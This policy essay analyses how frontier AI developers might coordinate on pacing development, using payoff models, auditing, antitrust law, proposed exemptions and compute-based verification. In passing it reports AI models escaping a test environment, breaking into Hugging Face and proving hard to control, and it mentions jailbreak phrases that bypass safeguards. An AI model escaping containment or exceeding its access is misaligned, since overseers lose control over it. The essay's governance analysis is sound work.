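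OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. It calls this "a real competitive cost", which supports its claim that cautious developers need shared rules. Google DeepMind has sent more mixed signals. Hassabis said in January that a somewhat slower pace would be better, if others agreed, and Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, lists him among the leaders who endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours. Yet on 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Amodei's plan would allow some self-improvement, but it is the process he most wants to slow.

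Employees have gone further than their chief executives. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on 24 November and based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others think training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

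OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. Neither company said whether the models are controllable. Anthropic is right about internal use, as the Hugging Face incident showed, but its point makes the employees' fears more serious, because a model that is hard to control is dangerous even before anyone decides whether to release it.

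The Axios report relies on unnamed people, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. But it fits other evidence. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10%, according to Trent. Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic disclosed its pause on releases.

### Commercial interest on every side

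Nvidia sells more chips when developers build faster. At the summit in Scotland where Huang said that unready products should wait, he also projected that chip sales would double (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*). Anthropic may benefit from the opposite policy. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If every developer slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Compulsory tests and embedded evaluators also cost a small newcomer proportionally more than a company worth over a trillion dollars, so Trent writes that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat".

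OpenAI has interests too. Shared limits would hold back a rival that had overtaken it, and OpenAI already uses the measure it proposed. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, and all three rent out the computers that AI runs on. All the leaders in the table have interests that could influence their statements.

Self-interest can explain why a leader might want to believe something, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. If Amodei had opposed pacing, critics could have said that Anthropic wanted to sell more models before its share offering. Since self-interest could explain either position, it can't be used to decide which one is right. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous. He objects to letting the industry set its own pace, which is an argument for regulation and against trusting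 Amodei, but not against pacing.

A leader's motive matters most when outsiders have to take the leader's word. Readers can accept that AI research is speeding up without trusting Amodei, because METR has studied it, and they can accept that better models can find flaws in software without trusting Huang. But Huang's figure of zero and Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover each rest largely on the judgment of someone with money at stake. So does Amodei's statement that neither a safety incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay to Anthropic's next model. That statement is worth checking after the Axios report, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check it.

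## How to work out what the differences mean for coordination

Anthropic could wait longer than 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, without falling behind its rivals, if they waited too. Whether they could all agree to this depends on how compatible their existing commitments are and whether any company would gain by breaking the agreement.

### Four things to coordinate on

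The table runs from the easiest kind of coordination to the hardest.

| What companies would do | Commitments that support it | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety information | The 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum | Nvidia and xAI, which were outside the Forum at the end of 2024; AMD, TSMC and most other chip companies |
| Use common tests and audit standards | The White House Accord and the Paris Call | Amazon from both; Microsoft from the accord; Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI from Paris |
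| Set common limits on release | None: the Seoul signatories each set their own | Everyone |
| Pace development together | None: four leaders have endorsed the idea | Everyone |

Sharing information is easy because both sides usually gain. If someone finds a phrase that makes Claude ignore its safeguards, the same phrase may work on Gemini, so a warning from Anthropic helps Google with little downside for Anthropic. But in 2023 the companies promised only to "work toward" sharing, and they are most guarded about their most important models. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, cites an argument that fear of antitrust law may keep such tests away from unreleased models, which include the one that broke into Hugging Face.

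Common tests would take more work, but companies would not have to agree on how much danger is too much. They would only have to measure it in the same way, with the same baseline and the model's refusals switched off. The Washington and Paris signatories risk developing different standards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts, so they are in the best position to push for a single standard.

If all developers had the same limits on release, the same bad result would lead any of them to hold back a model. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve safety frameworks it compared. But each of the nine companies chose its own conditions, and the frameworks of Nvidia, Cohere and Magic had none.

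Pacing requires the most of developers, because they would have to give up months of progress on a model that may turn out to be harmless. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Those endorsements set no limit, and until the labs agree on a rate, nobody can show that one of them is going too fast.

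### An example with two developers

In this hypothetical example, two developers have each finished a model that might be dangerous. Each can hold its model back for more safety work or release it now. The numbers are invented and represent what each developer gains.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

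If B holds back, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and nothing by holding back. A gets 1 more by releasing in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So even if neither is reckless, both release and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Now suppose both companies have pledged to hold back. A company that breaks the pledge still gains 1, but someone detects the breach with probability *p*, and the company then loses *c*. Its average loss from a breach is *p* × *c*, so holding back becomes the better choice once *p* × *c* exceeds 1. If *p* is 0.3, *c* has to exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.33.

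Auditors raise *p*. If an auditor inside the company would catch eight breaches in ten, *p* is 0.8 and *c* only has to exceed 1.25. Amodei calls embedding evaluators in companies the key step for verifying any promise about pacing, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

The auditors also need to be accurate. If they have a probability *q* of wrongly accusing a company that held back, then a company that keeps the pledge may be punished too, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *c* > 1. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, *c* has to exceed 1.67. An auditor who accuses every company is useless, because a company that expects to be punished either way has no reason to hold back.

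If a pledge has no penalties, *c* is zero. The White House Accord will give each signatory an auditor, but the accord itself sets no penalty for a breach, so *p* × *c* is zero even if the auditor catches every breach. Legal penalties add to *c*, though often not enough. If one unit in the example is worth $1 billion, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation is 0.001 units, which is too small even if detection is certain. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with €100 billion in turnover is roughly 3 units, which is enough to make holding back worthwhile if the chance of detection is above about one in three. But that fine applies only to breaches of the AI Act, and breaking a joint pledge may not breach the Act.

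### What the example leaves out

A company that breaks a commitment can also lose its reputation, even when nobody can fine it. Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes reward responsible practices, as job candidates do. If he is right, a developer that broke a pledge might lose engineers and sales. This effect is hard to rely on, since some customers would probably forgive the breach to get the better model.

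Developers also release models every few months, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose that after one breach both developers abandon the pledge and release everything from then on. The one that broke it gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If the chance of another round is always above one in three, breaking the pledge leaves a developer worse off on average, even without a fine. This works only if the other developer notices the breach and can still compete. A company that expected its next model to give it a lasting lead would not worry much about later rounds.

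An agreement is harder to keep when there are more developers. If each developer is 95% likely to keep its word, the chance that all of them do is about 90% with two developers and about 60% with ten. Some developers may also never sign the agreement.

The numbers also depend on the assumption that both companies do better when both hold back. Huang would probably reject that, since he thinks speed and safety go together.

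A more serious problem is that the payoff table leaves out the public. Two airlines deciding whether to keep fares high face the same incentives, since each would gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does than if both do. When two AI developers each get 3 for holding back, the gain might come from avoiding a disaster or from giving customers less for their money. Such agreements are suspect under competition law because outsiders often can't tell where the gain comes from.

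### The chip supplier

The example can also include a chip supplier that sells to both developers. If it earns 2 from each developer that trains at full speed and 1 from each that holds back, it earns 4 when both race and 2 when both hold back. Audits alone don't change these figures, because being audited doesn't change how many chips a developer needs.

So the supplier has a reason to welcome audits and resist pacing, as Huang does. Pacing wouldn't necessarily hurt Nvidia, though. Developers that slowed their training could use the same chips to serve customers or run safety tests, and a serious accident might lead to rules that hurt sales far more than pacing would.

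### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks take into account what their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. The change may apply only to the danger those capabilities pose. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

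From October 2024, Anthropic had a similar provision that let it lower its safeguards if a rival's carelessness already posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Its February 2026 policy depended more on what rivals did. TIME reported that Anthropic promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It also promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

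The reasoning behind these clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model. A careful company that stops may also lose influence over the field without reducing the risk much.

The objection is that the least careful company can end up setting the standard for the others. Suppose three developers' models refuse 95%, 90% and 85% of dangerous requests. The third developer runs short of money and lets its refusal rate drop to 60%. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the other two could then lower their rates to just above 60% without breaking their policies. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

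The clauses could still help maintain standards, because a company gains less from lowering its own first if it expects its rivals to follow. But the public bears the risk if a company does lower its standards in response.

Anthropic's promise to delay is weak in a different way, since it applies only when Anthropic is ahead. In a race as close as the current one, two developers could each make such a promise and neither would have to wait.

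A promise to become stricter when others do is more useful. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes one from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. The institute expects that Anthropic "would slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest rivals did the same and everyone could verify it. If OpenAI and Google made the same promise, none of the three companies would have to risk holding back alone. But "expect" is weaker than "commit". The institute also acknowledges that a credible pause would require agreement on what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and nobody has settled these questions yet.

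### The Frontier Model Forum and the accord's meetings

The Frontier Model Forum is the main body through which developers already work together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Ee and O'Brien say its aims include best practices for responsible development and standardized, independent evaluations of what models can do.

The Forum has published reports on how to test models for dangerous abilities, and with several foundations it set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. This is more specific than the 2023 promise to work toward sharing. But outsiders can't see how much the members share, and the Forum is not a regulator and can't punish a member for withholding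 information.

Sharing seems patchy even where the companies' interests align. They all want to stop Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. Yet Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says US companies are not working together to prevent it, and calls for a targeted change in antitrust law.

The signatories of the White House Accord have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. That work is most likely to connect with the government through the administration's AI task force. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, at the start of a 120-day window that would end in mid-February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks of AI, covering three areas: cybersecurity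 and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and control of models and accountability for them. It also plans to consult developers. Neither the three areas nor the deadlines that the companies agreed in December include pacing.

The accord doesn't provide for signatories to police each other, although President Trump said "They're going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The accord gives Google no right to inspect OpenAI, and each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits. To police each other, signatories would at least have to see one another's audit results.

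Membership is also a problem, because a standard that either group wrote alone would leave out two large developers. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord, while Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but were not in the Forum at the end of 2024.

### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But a few kinds are illegal "per se", so the court won't consider a justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products, so a court might well treat it as an agreement to limit output.

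Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public, and in 1978 the Supreme Court called that argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition leads to better results, and judges are reluctant to accept that an industry is too dangerous for competition.

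The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others with similar models pause too. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct deal, although one company's failed test still stops another's work. A formal agreement among the developers is the riskiest. Inspections and penalties would raise *p* and *c* in the example, but they are also good evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

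The easier kinds of coordination also carry less legal risk. Two developers can warn each other about a security flaw without limiting anyone's output, as long as they don't also discuss prices or launch dates. Shared tests are riskier because companies can use a safety standard to keep a rival out. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire safety association to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court let a plastic producer's antitrust case stand.

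Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' public replies as acceptance.

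Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. A day later, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use this sequence to argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

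The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress for a law (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their case looks weak if it rests only on the public replies, because companies can agree that progress is too fast without agreeing how fast to go. Lehane's statement helps them more, but they would still need to show that the private work was about limiting development and not, say, about common tests.

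Even a weak case can make companies cautious, because the plaintiffs are asking for three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers each lost $2 a month in value, the loss over a year would be $480 million, and three times that would be $1.44 billion.

An American exemption would not apply in Europe, where EU law specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

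### Proposed exemptions

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would exempt some safety cooperation. Companies could share information about serious risks, such as help with weapons, loss of human control and theft by hostile states. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, provided they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction.

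A company that was sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risks, for example by letting a careless developer take the lead.

These safeguards matter, but the bill has gaps. Companies would have to notify the department but would not need its approval, and their agreement would have no time limit. The notice would also be exempt from public records requests, so customers might never learn why a product was late. The clause that rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies only to sharing information, so for agreements to delay, the main protection is the requirement to prove a safety purpose.

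AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version, but no action beyond its introduction. The politics have since become harder. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks the combination would protect them from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion, but he is also a vice chair of the White House task force and attended the meeting that set the accord's deadlines, Stan reports. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes the same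 suspicion to the whole administration. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose structured safety talks instead.

Many specialists prefer official guidance. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on collaborations between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked the agencies to define safe harbors, meaning kinds of AI safety work they would not challenge. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, wants guidance that covers safety testing.

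In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert wanted Congress to regulate frontier AI instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep it safe.

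Guidance seems enough to let companies share information and use common tests. Since 1984, companies that notify the government of a joint research project have faced ordinary rather than triple damages if they lose a lawsuit over it, and Congress later extended this protection to bodies that set standards. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

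A letter would offer much less reassurance for pacing, because it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The presence of supportive officials doesn't provide immunity either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected that defense from oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices. The cleanest solution, as Felstead points out, is a law that requires developers to stop at set thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would also supply the missing penalty. Felstead considers it the least likely option in the near term, but companies are free to lobby for it together.

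### Chip and cloud companies as enforcers

Until there is such a law, the suppliers of computing power could in theory enforce an agreement. Sastry, Heim and colleagues make this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training a frontier model takes so many chips that it is hard to hide. Only a few companies make the chips, and outsiders can count them and withhold them. Counting ideas or stopping people from copying data is much harder.

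Suppose developers agree to tell one another about every training run above 10^26 operations. A cloud provider could do some of the checking from its billing records. Say a customer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but averages about 40% of that in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^26 operations. If the customer hasn't declared a run, the provider has a reason to ask what the chips were used for.

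A developer's chip use might have an innocent explanation, because developers use the same chips to serve customers. Traditional training tends to keep thousands of chips in constant contact, which a provider may be able to recognize without reading any data. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. A developer could also split the work evenly among three providers, so that each saw only a third. To see all of it, the providers would have to compare records, which their contracts with customers may forbid.

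A cloud provider could also raise *c*, because it can suspend a customer within hours, and a frontier developer can't do much without computers. A chip designer has less power over an existing data center. If Nvidia refused to sell to a developer, the chips it had already delivered would keep working for years, so the refusal would mainly affect the developer's next expansion.

The first objection is that suspending a developer costs the supplier money. If a developer pays its cloud provider $10 billion a year, a three-month suspension loses the provider $2.5 billion. The provider therefore has a good reason not to look too closely at what the developer does. The developer knows this, and the threat of suspension won't deter it if it doesn't expect to be suspended.

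Concentrated power is a more serious problem. Google would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether to cut off Anthropic, because Anthropic is its competitor and customer, and Google owns part of it. Google also trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centers, so under this system it would be checking itself. A developer might reasonably prefer having a careless rival to having a supplier that could shut it down.

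Competition law applies to suppliers too. If Nvidia and the cloud providers agreed to refuse a developer, that would be a group boycott. Separate contracts can also be illegal when each one depends on the others. Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one by one to limit their sales to discount warehouse clubs, on the understanding that their competitors would do the same, and in 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that this was illegal. Nvidia would run a similar risk if it asked each customer to accept a limit on training on the condition that the others did.

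The Schiff–Banks bill might help, since its exemption isn't restricted to developers. As the bill is worded, a cloud provider could join an agreement to limit training. That would also make the exemption more dangerous, because a few companies could then keep a new competitor from getting the computers it needs.

Foreign supply limits what any of this could achieve. American suppliers have no control over a Chinese developer that trains on Huawei's chips, and strict conditions might persuade customers in other countries to buy from Huawei too. This matters less for an agreement among American developers over the next year or two, because they depend heavily on Nvidia, TSMC and the big clouds. But an agreement that held back only American companies would get harder to defend as Chinese models caught up. Amodei's requests on chips are about China. Mowshowitz lists the three export bills Amodei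 supports, and none of them would have suppliers police American developers.

The objections apply much more strongly to giving suppliers the power to punish than to using their records. A cloud provider could send each developer's total computing use to that developer's existing external auditor. The auditor would compare it with the training runs the developer had declared and ask about any difference. No supplier would have to judge whether a model was dangerous, and no competitor would see the figures. For developers that own their data centers, such as Google, the auditor could compare the declared runs with the number of chips installed and the site's electricity use.

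This would raise *p* at little cost and needs only a clause in the contract between the developer and its provider. Any of the six White House Accord signatories could ask for that clause when it hires its auditor this month. A court or regulator would still have to supply *c*.
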